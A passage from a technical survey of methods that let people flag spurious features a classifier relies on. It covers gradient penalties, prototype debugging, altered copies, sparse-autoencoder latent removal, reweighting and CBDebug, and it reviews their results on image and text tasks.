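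A gradient only describes the effect of small changes. T is either in a note or not, and a network's output can be flat near both values but steep between them. The penalty would then be close to zero even though adding T still changed the prediction. For images, people also have to mark which pixels are irrelevant in each picture.

### Forbidding a visual pattern

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPDebug, a method for networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with a few stored patches, called prototypes. A user looks at each prototype, along with the training images that match it best, and can mark it as bad or as especially good, instead of marking pixels in each image. The program cuts out the pattern and adds it to a list of forbidden or valid patterns, either for one class or for all of them.

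Let act(p, q) measure how closely two patches match, and let K be the number of classes. For each class k, P_k is the set of prototypes, F_k the forbidden patterns and V_k the valid ones. The program then retrains the network with two extra terms:

- forgetting loss = (1/K) Σₖ max act(p, f), over all p in P_k and f in F_k;
- remembering loss = −(1/K) Σₖ min act(p, v), over all p in P_k and v in V_k.

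The first penalises the closest match between a prototype and a forbidden pattern. The second rewards prototypes for matching the valid patterns.

In a test with five bird species, the researchers added coloured squares to the training images of three of them. With three flags, one per square, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a network trained on clean images. An older method that penalises prototypes for matching irrelevant pixels did not perform as well, even with a mask for every training image.

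They also chose five species whose natural backgrounds misled the network. In the first round, the user rejected prototypes that showed branches and sky. For one species, the retrained network replaced the branches with a chain, much as the model at hospital A replaced T with U. After two rounds of corrections, the user accepted all the prototypes. The average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62, although the score for one species fell slightly.

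In the test most relevant to a hospital, the model had to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training and test images came from different collections, so a model that relied on annotations or scanner artefacts would probably do badly on the test images. After several rounds of feedback, F1 on those images rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large gain, but the final classifier was still poor. Marking the good patterns was important because spurious ones were so common that the network had trouble learning any others.

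### Adding altered copies

CAIPI, the program by Teso and Kersting, changes the training data instead of the loss. If someone flags part j of a case x with label y, the program adds c copies to the training set:

(x̄₁, y), (x̄₂, y), …, (x̄_c, y).

Each copy of x differs from it only in the flagged part, j. If a linear model gives two copies the same score, then w · (x̄₁ − x̄₂) = 0. Since the copies differ only in part j, the weight on that part must be zero. Teso and Kersting show that their copies push a linear classifier towards this condition without imposing it exactly.

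Suppose the developer at hospital A adds c copies of every note, randomly including or leaving out T in each copy. T then matches the outcome in (0.9 + 0.5c)/(1 + c) of the enlarged training set, which is 70% with one copy, 60% with three and 57% with five. S still matches the outcome in 80%, so adding one copy of each note is enough to make the model follow S.

When the template includes U, a single copy is not enough, because the copies leave U unchanged. The best model for the enlarged training set follows the two template lines when they agree, as they do in 95% of real notes, and follows S when they disagree. It scores 89.5% at A and 51.5% at B. More copies only make it rely on U instead of T. The clinician would do better to mark the whole template as irrelevant, so that the program randomises both lines.

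The value that the program puts in place of the flagged part also matters. Teso and Kersting suggest a random value, an alternative value, or the value from another training example with the same label. The last option would do nothing at hospital A, because if the program copied T from other patients who died, T would still be in 90% of those notes.

On the clothing pictures, CAIPI reached 82% accuracy with one copy per picture, while the gradient penalty reached 85%. With more copies, CAIPI did slightly better than the penalty. CAIPI also works with any kind of model, since it only changes the data.

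Training on altered copies assumes that altering the flagged part doesn't change the right answer. This is true of a film's title in a review, but not of the word "not". The method would also be wrong for asthma, because it would teach the model to ignore asthma.

### Copies and penalties in gender classification

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 1,830 photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female. Image classifiers often use objects or scenery as evidence of gender, so the study treated everything outside the person's outline as flagged. In each round, a program chose five photographs, either ones the network was unsure about or ones it had classified correctly with high confidence. The program then added altered copies, applied the gradient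 penalty, or did both. The table shows five of the 23 results for the main network.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of highlight on the background | Women's share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.6% | 0.74 | 53.8% |
| One copy, unsure photographs | 75.4% | 0.70 | 52.8% |
| Five copies, confident photographs | 66.1% | 0.58 | 52.0% |
| Penalty only, confident photographs (most accurate version) | 72.4% | 0.64 | 53.0% |
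| One copy and penalty, confident photographs (most accurate version) | 74.9% | 0.54 | 53.2% |

The networks shifted their focus towards the person, and combining both methods did this without losing accuracy. But the results were sensitive to the settings. Using five copies of the unsure photographs increased the background's share of the highlight to 0.82, which is worse than with no correction.

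Satriani and colleagues also conclude that the methods made the classifier fairer, because the errors were more evenly divided between men and women. The evidence for this is weak. With five copies of the confident photographs, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%, but the classifier made more errors on both groups. Per 100 test photographs, the number of misclassified women rose from about 14 to 18 and the number of misclassified men from about 12 to 16.

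The gain in accuracy from 74.6% to 75.4% amounts to one or two pictures. The losses are also hard to interpret, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. If the scenery in the test photographs still matches the stereotype, a network that ignores it should lose accuracy, just as the corrected model does at hospital A. A test with the scenery swapped would have been more informative. The outlines included clothing, so none of these corrections discouraged the network from classifying people by their clothes. Satriani and colleagues simulated the flags and say that a study with real users should come next.

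### Subtracting a latent

If a person flags a sparse autoencoder latent, the developer can remove its contribution while the network is running. Let x be the network's activity at one layer, z_j the activity of the flagged latent, and d_j the direction that this latent adds when the autoencoder rebuilds x. The developer replaces x with

x′ = x − z_j d_j.

If the next step is a linear classifier with weights v, its score changes by −z_j (v · d_j). Everything else in x stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The developer doesn't have to retrain the classifier and can easily undo the change. SHIFT, a method for text classifiers, removes flagged latents this way.

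Researchers have turned this into a benchmark, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes as a test of whether latents can remove a spurious correlation without retraining. A typical task is to predict someone's profession when gender is a misleading clue in the training data. *AbsTopK* (2025) scores the result as

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the right concept − accuracy before).

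If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the ideal classifier gets 90%, the score is 0.5.

The result depends on both the flag and how well the autoencoder separates ideas. If a latent represents both gender and profession, removing it damages the prediction. *Aligned Training* (2026) changed only how the autoencoder was trained, which consistently improved the scores on Pythia, a small language model.

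Removing one latent can also have very little effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) switched off eight latents of an aircraft classifier, one at a time. On average, this lowered the classifier's margin in favor of the right answer by 0.113 in log odds, which reduces the odds by about 11%. Switching a latent off only at the place in the image where it was most active lowered the margin by 0.007. These latents marked regions that mattered to the prediction, but the network had the same evidence in other latents and other places. The latents were not spurious, but a spurious signal spread out in the same way would remain after one flagged latent was removed.

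### Reweighting the cases

The last mechanism changes how much each note counts in training, without editing the notes. Hospital A has few notes in which T predicts the wrong outcome. If those notes count for more, T stops predicting death.

The right weight for a note with template status t and outcome y is

u(t, y) = P(t) P(y) / P(t, y).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if T and the outcome were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. A patient who died and has T in the note gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56. One who survived and has T in the note gets 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. Out of 1,000 notes, the 450 in the first group then count as 250, and so do the 50 in the second.

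Counting works for one yes/no feature, but not for twenty flagged features that can each take any value. Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019) showed in *Permutation Weighting* how to get the weights from an ordinary classifier. They designed the method to estimate treatment effects from records of patients who had not been assigned treatments at random, by trying to make treatment independent of patients' characteristics. For a flag, the method works as follows.

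1. Make a second copy of the dataset and shuffle the outcomes, so that they no longer depend on the flagged features.
2. Train a classifier to tell shuffled cases from real ones, using only the flagged features and the outcome.
3. If η is the classifier's probability that a case is shuffled, give the real case a weight of η / (1 − η).

The third step works because the two datasets are the same size. The chance that a case with values (t, y) is shuffled is P(t)P(y) / [P(t)P(y) + P(t, y)], so the odds are P(t)P(y) / P(t, y), which is the weight we want. At hospital A, about 250 shuffled notes and 450 real ones combine T with death, so the weight for those notes is about 250/450, or 0.56. One shuffle can leave some correlation by chance, so Arbour and colleagues repeat the procedure and average the weights.

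Reweighting on T also removes the link between U and death, even though nobody has flagged U. After reweighting, T appears in the notes of half the patients who died and half of those who survived. U agrees with T 95% of the time in both groups, so it also appears in half of each. S keeps its link with death because it is independent of T among patients with the same outcome. The best model therefore uses S alone and scores 80% at both hospitals.

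This works because U is linked with death only through T. If the ward's staff also added U directly for their sickest patients, some of U's link with death would remain. If S were correlated with T, reweighting could weaken a legitimate predictor.

The method also wastes data. By a standard measure, (Σu)² / Σu², the 1,000 weighted notes at A are as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. The method would fail if every patient who died had T in the note and nobody else did, because there would be no exceptions to count more heavily. Altered copies would still work, because they create the missing combinations.

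### CBDebug

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, combined deletion, reweighting and altered images. Their program, CBDebug, is for concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on a set of readable concepts and then predict from those scores alone. They tested it on two kinds:

- A post-hoc concept bottleneck takes a finished image network and scores how well each picture matches words such as "beach" or "hooked beak". A linear formula turns the scores into a prediction.
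- PIP-Net learns its own concepts as recurring image patches, which people see as examples.

The procedure has five steps.

1. People flag concepts, and the developer sets their weights to zero.
2. For each training image i, the program records the scores of the flagged concepts, v_i. Flags on a few concepts thus become labels for thousands of images.
3. The program computes u_i = η(y_i, v_i) / (1 − η(y_i, v_i)) by permutation weighting, averaging over five shuffles. It uses cross-validation, so that the classifier never scores images it was trained on.
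4. It alters some images and keeps their labels. The chance of altering image i is [(u_max − u_i) / (u_max − u_min)]^γ, with γ usually set to 2, so it mostly alters images in which the spurious feature points the right way. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show flagged concepts. For the post-hoc model, it blends 75% of the image with 25% of a picture of a flagged concept.
5. It retrains the model on these images with the weights u_i. In the post-hoc model, it retrains only the final formula.

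Six computer science students flagged concepts for both models on two datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift. MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs, and its spurious feature is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors. Enouen and Galhotra trained each model three times from different random starting points, and two students flagged each version. In a separate test of the post-hoc model, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the flags. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with standard deviations.

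| Correction | Post-hoc model, students' flags | Post-hoc model, language model's flags | PIP-Net, students' flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 71.9% ± 2.7 |
| Removal only | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 2.5% ± 1.1 | 74.4% ± 2.2 |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 38.0% ± 5.5 | 72.5% ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting without altered images | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 61.9% ± 15.8 | 74.2% ± 4.8 |
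| Altered images without reweighting | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 32.9% ± 6.7 | 75.5% ± 2.9 |
| CBDebug | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 58.3% ± 6.0 | 79.4% ± 4.3 |

Removal alone badly damaged the post-hoc model but slightly helped PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because the post-hoc model uses only about 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net uses 100 to 200. If a few background concepts provide most of the evidence, removing them leaves little. The remaining weights may also be unbalanced. If people remove "beach" and "lake" but not "forest", the formula loses much of its evidence for waterbirds but keeps its evidence for landbirds. Something like this probably happened on the celebrity photographs, where removal based on the language model's flags reduced average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

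Ordinary retraining repaired some of this damage but introduced proxies for the flagged concepts. On Waterbirds, the five most important concepts in the retrained post-hoc model included two new ones, "water" and "bamboo". On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". People had flagged one sign of an indoor scene, and the model switched to another, as the model at hospital A did with U. After CBDebug, the most important concepts on Waterbirds were all parts or features of birds.

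Reweighting produced most of the improvement in the post-hoc model, and altering images alone produced none when using the students' flags. For PIP-Net, combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. ProtoPDebug, which Enouen and Galhotra also tested on PIP-Net, left worst-group accuracy at 71.6%, but it was designed for several rounds of flagging and each student flagged concepts only once. An automatic method that uses no flags reached 75.4%, about four points below the result with the students' flags.

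CBDebug only partly breaks the link between bird and background. For one student's flags, Enouen and Galhotra report the average weight in each group of training images. The last column shows the result of applying the formula for u to the true backgrounds.

| Training images | Number | CBDebug's average weight | Weight that would remove the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
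| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weights reduce the correlation between bird type and background, but they are too close to 1 to remove it. After weighting, the share of waterbirds with land behind them rises from 5% to about 39%, but the share for landbirds is still about 88%. The scores of a few flagged concepts capture the background imperfectly, and the classifier that computes the weights also makes errors.

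The large spreads also limit what we can conclude. With a standard deviation of 16 points, one developer could get a result near 70% and another near 35%. CBDebug very probably improves the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it is better than reweighting alone. On MetaShift, the results varied less and the gains were smaller. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.3% for the post-hoc model and from 52.4% to 57.3% for PIP-Net.

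The students had an easy job because their instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves in snow and said that the post-hoc model's list had been seeded with potentially spurious concepts. Even so, students who looked at the same post-hoc model agreed only 51.4% of the time on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift. For PIP-Net, where they saw image patches, agreement was 97.9% and 82.4%. The language model's instructions defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object, so its success shows that it could apply a rule about birds and backgrounds, but is little evidence about whether it could judge a feature like asthma.

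Enouen and Galhotra's one medical test used photographs of skin lesions, and the flags came from the language model rather than dermatologists. The spurious features included rulers, ink marks, hair and bubbles in the gel doctors put on the skin. The test sets were designed to catch models that relied on these features. The original model's AUC was 0.393, worse than guessing. Removal alone gave 0.417 ± 0.169, reweighting 0.526 ± 0.052 and CBDebug 0.580 ± 0.116. Altering images without reweighting lowered the AUC to 0.186, perhaps because blending skin photographs with artificial textures makes them unrealistic. CBDebug helped here too, but an AUC of 0.58 is too low to be useful for diagnosis.

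CBDebug applies each flag to every class, so unlike ProtoPDebug, it can't make a model ignore snow when recognising wolves but use it when recognising winter scenes.

### Choosing a mechanism

| Mechanism | What it needs | What it costs | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and refit | A feature that the developer can isolate | Any legitimate information in the feature | Proxies such as U |
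| Penalise the gradient | Flags on individual inputs, a model with gradients and a choice of λ₁ | Extra computation; accuracy, if λ₁ is too large | Proxies; jumps between the values of a yes/no feature |
| Add altered copies | A way to alter the flagged part without changing the right answer | A larger training set, possibly with unrealistic cases | Any proxy that the copies leave unaltered |
| Subtract a latent | An autoencoder with a readable latent for the feature | Any other information that the latent carries | The same idea in other latents |
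| Reweight the cases | The feature's value in every case, and some cases where it points the wrong way | Much of the effective sample size; less stable results | Proxies linked with the outcome in some other way; errors in the recorded values |

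## Results in text classification

Researchers have been asking people which features a classifier should stop using for longer in text than in any other domain. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2024 and used models far smaller than today's, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. The differences between tasks are more useful, because flagging features helped a lot on some tasks, did almost nothing on others, and sometimes made the classifier worse.

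### Deleting words by hand

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME's highlights in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell whether a post came from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. The posts contain header lines and authors' names that predict the group very well but are no use for classifying other text. To find out how much this mattered, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also made a cleaned classifier by removing many of the misleading features themselves.

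| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the words | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

As at hospital A, the wrong classifier scores higher on held-out data. Crowd workers who compared explanations from the two classifiers mostly chose the right one, after seeing only six documents with six highlighted words each.

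Other crowd workers then tried to repair the worse classifier. They knew the basics of religion but weren't machine-learning experts, and nobody told them about the web pages. In the first round, ten people each saw ten posts, with ten highlighted words per post, and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, which produced ten new classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of those ten, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the third round.

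Accuracy on the web pages improved, though the paper shows the accuracy for each round only in a graph. The results also varied less with each round, because later workers made up for poor choices by earlier ones. Three people worked on each classifier for an average of 3.6 minutes each, or just under 11 minutes in total. Together they saw at most 300 highlighted words and deleted about 200, at least two thirds of what they saw.

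Working in rounds also gives people a chance to catch proxies, such as one author's name that replaces another's after retraining.

The choice of posts also made a difference. When a program chose varied posts, people removed more words and ended up with better classifiers than when it chose posts at random. The program works as follows:

1. It runs LIME on every post. Let W_ij be the size of word j's weight in post i, or zero if the word isn't in the explanation.
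2. It gives each word an importance I_j = √(Σᵢ W_ij).
3. It scores a set of posts by adding up the importance of every word that appears in at least one of their explanations.
4. Starting from an empty set, it keeps adding the post that raises this score most, until it has ten.

A word's importance is the square root of its total weight, so words with total weights of 100, 25 and 1 have importances of 10, 5 and 1. Once the set includes a post that shows the first word, another post with it adds nothing for that word, while a post that shows the second word adds 5. Choosing the post that adds the most at each step always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

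The experiment had no group that deleted words without seeing explanations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from LIME. But it shows that people without technical training can repair a classifier whose faults are easy to recognise.

### Switching off hidden features

A neural network combines words into internal features, and people can judge those instead of single words. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested this with small networks that had 30 features each. Each feature detects a certain kind of phrase, two to four words long, and its value is the strength of the best match in the text.

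1. For each feature, a program collects the best-matching phrases from the training texts and draws a word cloud, with stronger matches in larger type.
2. Ten crowd workers say which class the cloud suggests, or that it could be either.
3. If the majority's answer differs from the class that the network uses the feature for, the program disables the feature. The network's output was softmax(Wf + b), where f holds the feature values, W and b are the final layer's weights and constants, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. It becomes softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b). Q has a column of zeros for each disabled feature and ones everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry.
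4. The program retrains the final layer on the original data and leaves the features themselves unchanged.

In a preliminary test, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues checked whether people can tell good features from bad ones. They trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and used the workers' ratings to sort the features into thirds. The networks started with a macro F1 (the average F1 over the classes) of 0.732. Disabling the best-rated third lowered it to 0.676 and disabling the middle third to 0.710, while disabling the worst-rated third raised it to 0.743.

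The ratings were much less useful for another kind of network, which reads a text word by word in both directions. Disabling its best-rated features only lowered its score from 0.799 to 0.798. The researchers suspect that their word clouds described these features inaccurately. Even in the original kind of network, a low rating didn't always mean a feature was useless. When the task was to sort products into four categories, disabling the worst-rated third of the features lowered the score from 0.829 to 0.821.

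The main experiments used larger training sets. Two of them also tested the networks on texts from other sources. The table shows macro F1.

| Training texts | Features disabled, on average | Test texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on Christianity and atheism | 14.3 of 30 | Same source | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| | | Web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery | 6 of 30 | Same source | 0.862 | 0.856 |
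| | | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The religious posts came from the collection that Ribeiro and colleagues used, but without headers and footers. Names such as Keith and Schneider still counted as evidence of atheism. With nearly half of the features removed based on the crowd's answers, the networks lost a little accuracy on posts but gained much more on web pages.

The gain on music reviews was only 0.006. One of the disabled features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in favourable reviews of clothes. The crowd correctly judged that a child's age isn't an opinion, but most of the other features were already sound, so there was little to correct. *UNMASK* reports a similar result for sentiment. It found no shortcut that the model exploited, and correcting for the candidate shortcuts anyway did not help.

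### When the flags increased the bias

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried to reduce gender bias in two classifiers. One decided from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse, and the other detected abusive posts. They measured bias by comparing error rates. If t is a group, such as texts that mention women, the gap in false positives is

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the share of all negative cases that the classifier wrongly calls positive. Suppose it calls 10% of all harmless posts abusive, 8% of those that mention men and 25% of those that mention women. The gap is then 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. The gap in false negatives works the same way for positive cases that the classifier misses.

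The crowd workers were instructed not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class. One annotator then went through all the features again, using a stricter rule that disabled any feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word.

| Task | Correction | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | None | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
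| | Crowd's answers | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| | Stricter rule | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | None | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| | Crowd's answers | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| | Stricter rule | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The crowd's answers reduced both gaps for biographies with little loss in performance, but widened both for abusive posts. The bias also grew when the researchers tested the same networks on Wikipedia comments.

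The workers probably gave sensible answers to the question they were asked. Many of the abuse detector's features responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. A worker choosing between "abusive", "not abusive" and "either" will call that abusive, so the feature stays. With 12 other features removed, the retrained final layer may have relied more on these mixed ones. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with what happens when a model loses T and still has U.

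The stricter rule removed 18 of the 30 features, which reduced the bias but lowered F1 by four points. Judging more carefully can't fix this, because people can only keep or remove a whole feature, even when it mixes gender with other information. Smaller units would help, but they take more work to judge. BERT, a widely used language model at the time, has 768 features where these networks had 30.

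### Marking what a classifier should use

People can also mark the evidence that a classifier should use. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, used film reviews in which annotators had marked phrases showing the reviewer's opinion, such as "worst film since Johnny English". The annotators had marked these phrases years earlier for another study, without seeing any model's explanations. Earlier studies with neural networks had found almost no benefit from such marks, but they had mostly tested on texts from the same source as the training data.

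Katakkar and colleagues trained on 1,200 reviews and tested the results on other kinds of text. They compared three ways to use the marks:

- Tagging: a network learns to predict the opinion and to find the marked phrases at the same time.
- Extraction: one network learns to pick out the evidence, and another makes its prediction from the extracted words alone.
- Contrast: for a simple linear classifier, a program removes some of the marked phrases from a review x to make a weaker version v. Training then pushes y w · (x − v) above a set margin, where y is +1 or −1 for the opinion and w holds the word weights. The missing phrases therefore have to count towards the right answer.

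The contrast method makes copies that change the parts that should matter, whereas CAIPI's copies change the parts that should not. The table shows accuracy. BERT and ELECTRA are neural language models already trained on large amounts of text.

| Model | Use of marks | Film reviews | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 85.9% | 78.1% | 86.8% | 70.6% |
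| | Tagging | 89.9% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 73.2% |
| | Extraction | 90.4% | 92.3% | 91.6% | 68.6% |
| ELECTRA | None | 93.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| | Tagging | 91.8% | 75.5% | 84.6% | 72.5% |
| | Extraction | 93.1% | 84.2% | 94.7% | 66.7% |
| Linear | None | 75.2% | 50.9% | 55.7% | 49.8% |
| | Contrast | 79.1% | 68.7% | 74.8% | 58.0% |

ELECTRA shows the pattern most clearly. With extraction, its accuracy stayed the same on film reviews but rose by almost 16 points on Yelp reviews, so testing only on film reviews would have shown no benefit from the marks.

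Often, only a quarter of the reviews needed marks. With tagging, 300 marked reviews raised ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp to 84.5%, about the same as 1,200 did. The paper reports that a quarter of the marks produced gains of roughly six points for both networks on Amazon and Yelp, but its results for BERT on Yelp show a rise of only 0.1 points.

The marks did not help with natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On pairs from a different collection, ELECTRA's F1 score was 86.5% without marks, 81.9% with tagging and 77.1% with extraction. Marks also lowered its score on pairs from the original source.

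Katakkar and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the vocabulary people marked. People marked 21% of the distinct words at least once in the film reviews and 80% in the sentence pairs. A word like "amazing" favours a positive review almost wherever it appears, so a model can learn to look for it. No word suggests implication in general, because a word's role depends on the other sentence in the pair. When people have marked most of the vocabulary, the marks hardly narrow down what the model should use.

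This is probably only part of the reason. Fewer than half of the words marked in film reviews also appear in the Amazon reviews, and only 48% of those lean towards the same opinion in both. Extraction still raised accuracy on Amazon by 11 to 14 points, perhaps because it stopped the networks from using the unmarked words. In the sentence pairs, however, the unmarked words may be necessary to understand the marked ones.

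The marks may also have strengthened a misleading cue, the overlap in vocabulary between the two sentences. Across all words, overlap averaged 0.25 for implication and 0.16 for contradiction, where 1 means identical vocabulary. Across only the marked words, it averaged 0.30 and 0.09. A model that concentrates on the marked words could therefore be more likely to treat overlap as a sign of implication, which is the mistake in the example of the actor who paid the doctor.

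### Simulated users

Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) built *XMD*, a web tool that lets people correct a text classifier's highlights by clicking on words. The tool retrains the classifier with a penalty on the distance between each clicked word's importance and a target of 0 for "remove" or 1 for "add". People can correct one text at a time or give an instruction about a word wherever it appears.

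The accuracy tests used simulated rather than live feedback. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues treated existing annotations of the evidence as clicks in the sentiment test, and accuracy on film reviews from another collection rose from 82.0% to 94.5%. For hate speech, they used a list of words for groups, such as "muslims", as if someone had clicked "remove" on each.

In the hate speech experiments, the same list of flagged words could raise or lower accuracy, depending on which posts the penalty applied to. On one outside collection of posts, accuracy was 64.5% before the correction. It fell as low as 59.3% when the penalty applied to posts the classifier had labelled correctly, and rose as high as 67.9% when it applied to posts the classifier had labelled wrongly.

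People used the tool only in a test of annotation speed. Two graduate students annotated 50 texts, taking about 60 seconds per text when they corrected the model's highlights and about 110 seconds when they marked the evidence from scratch.

### SHIFT

The abuse detector's features mixed gender with abuse. Sparse autoencoder latents are one way to get smaller units, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used them in SHIFT, a method that subtracts the latents a person judges irrelevant. They tested it on a particularly hard case, in which the training biographies described only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Reweighting can't help here because there are no counterexamples to upweight, and errors on similar biographies can't reveal that the classifier relies on gender.

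The classifier was a linear formula on top of the language model Pythia-70M. SHIFT has four steps.

1. A program estimates how much each latent contributes to the classifier's success. Let m be the classifier's loss, −log C(y | x), where C(y | x) is the probability that it gives to the right profession. The effect of a latent with activity a is m(x with a set to 0) − m(x), which is positive if switching the latent off makes the classifier worse. Since testing every latent separately would take too long, the program estimates the effect as −a times the average slope of m at ten points between 0 and a.
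2. A person inspects the latents with large effects. For each one, they see the texts that activate it most and the words that it makes the language model more or less likely to produce.
3. The developer switches off the latents that the person judged irrelevant.
4. If necessary, the developer retrains the classifier on the same biographies, with those latents still off.

The program found 67 latents, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Many of these made words associated with women more likely. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's third column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting professor as male and nurse as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50%.

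| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

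This is one of the strongest results for flags in any field. With no labels beyond the biased ones, people's judgements made the classifier perform nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. It did as well on average as a classifier whose latents were chosen by a program using the gender labels, and better in the worst group. After retraining, the classifier's answers matched gender even less often, although retraining could have reintroduced gender through other latents.

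The smaller units seem to have been essential. Marks and colleagues also tried to judge the network's own neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when a program chose neurons using the gender labels, the result was much worse than with the smaller units.

However, only the researchers judged the latents, and they already knew the fault because they had planted it. Most readers could probably tell that a latent for women's names has nothing to do with being a nurse, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the 55 an outsider would have found. Later that year, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) mapped the latents behind a classifier of the same kind of biographies, and people again labelled the latents from examples.

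### Replacing the person with a program

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. In one version, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human judge. It rated from 0 to 4 how closely a latent related to concepts such as gender and profession, based on five texts that strongly activated the latent and five words that the latent promoted.

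The researchers compared these ratings with their own labels for 60 examples and revised the instructions where the two differed. Cohen's kappa then reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which is only moderate agreement. If they computed kappa on the examples they used to revise the instructions, agreement on new latents could be lower. Claude also tended to miss connections.

Another version picked the latents with a small classifier trained to recognise gender instead of a judge. This is much faster, but it needs the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. Scores with and without Claude's filtering were highly correlated (r = 0.81), so the judge made little difference to which autoencoders scored best.

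*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes the test in a larger suite, where the test's main results come from switching off 20 latents. The benchmark's designers decided in advance which signals are legitimate, so nobody judges this during the test. A good score is therefore evidence about an autoencoder, but not about how well people can flag latents.

The score is doubtful even as a measure of autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that when the test switched off 500 latents, the score fell as an autoencoder received more training, which would mean that an untrained one was better. With 10 latents, this still happened for two of four autoencoders. On artificial data where the right latents were known, the score moved in the wrong direction when the test removed many latents. The paper concluded that researchers should stop using the score to evaluate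 autoencoders. This weakens the evidence for the improvements that *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* and other recent work report on this task, but it doesn't affect the original result, which Marks and colleagues measured directly on balanced biographies.

In concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025), the developer removes unwanted concepts from a language model's internal activity while fine-tuning it. The model then has to learn the task without them, whereas SHIFT removes such concepts after a classifier has learned to use them. A person or an automated system still has to flag the unwanted concepts, so the method depends on the quality of those flags as much as SHIFT does.

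### Recent work with users

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a pilot study from September 2026 in which people examined a classifier whose faults nobody had listed in advance. The classifier sorted news articles into world, sports, business and science or technology. The autoencoder had 6,144 latents, too many to read, so the tool ranked them by how they related to the classifier's answers. A user could ask, for example, which latents were most often active in science articles that the classifier had called business.

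Five PhD students who worked on interpretability each explored the classifier for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful, but some latents had no clear meaning. Others had high error rates, but the errors looked reasonable in the short extracts shown. Without the full article, the students couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Most also wanted to see all the latents active in a given text.

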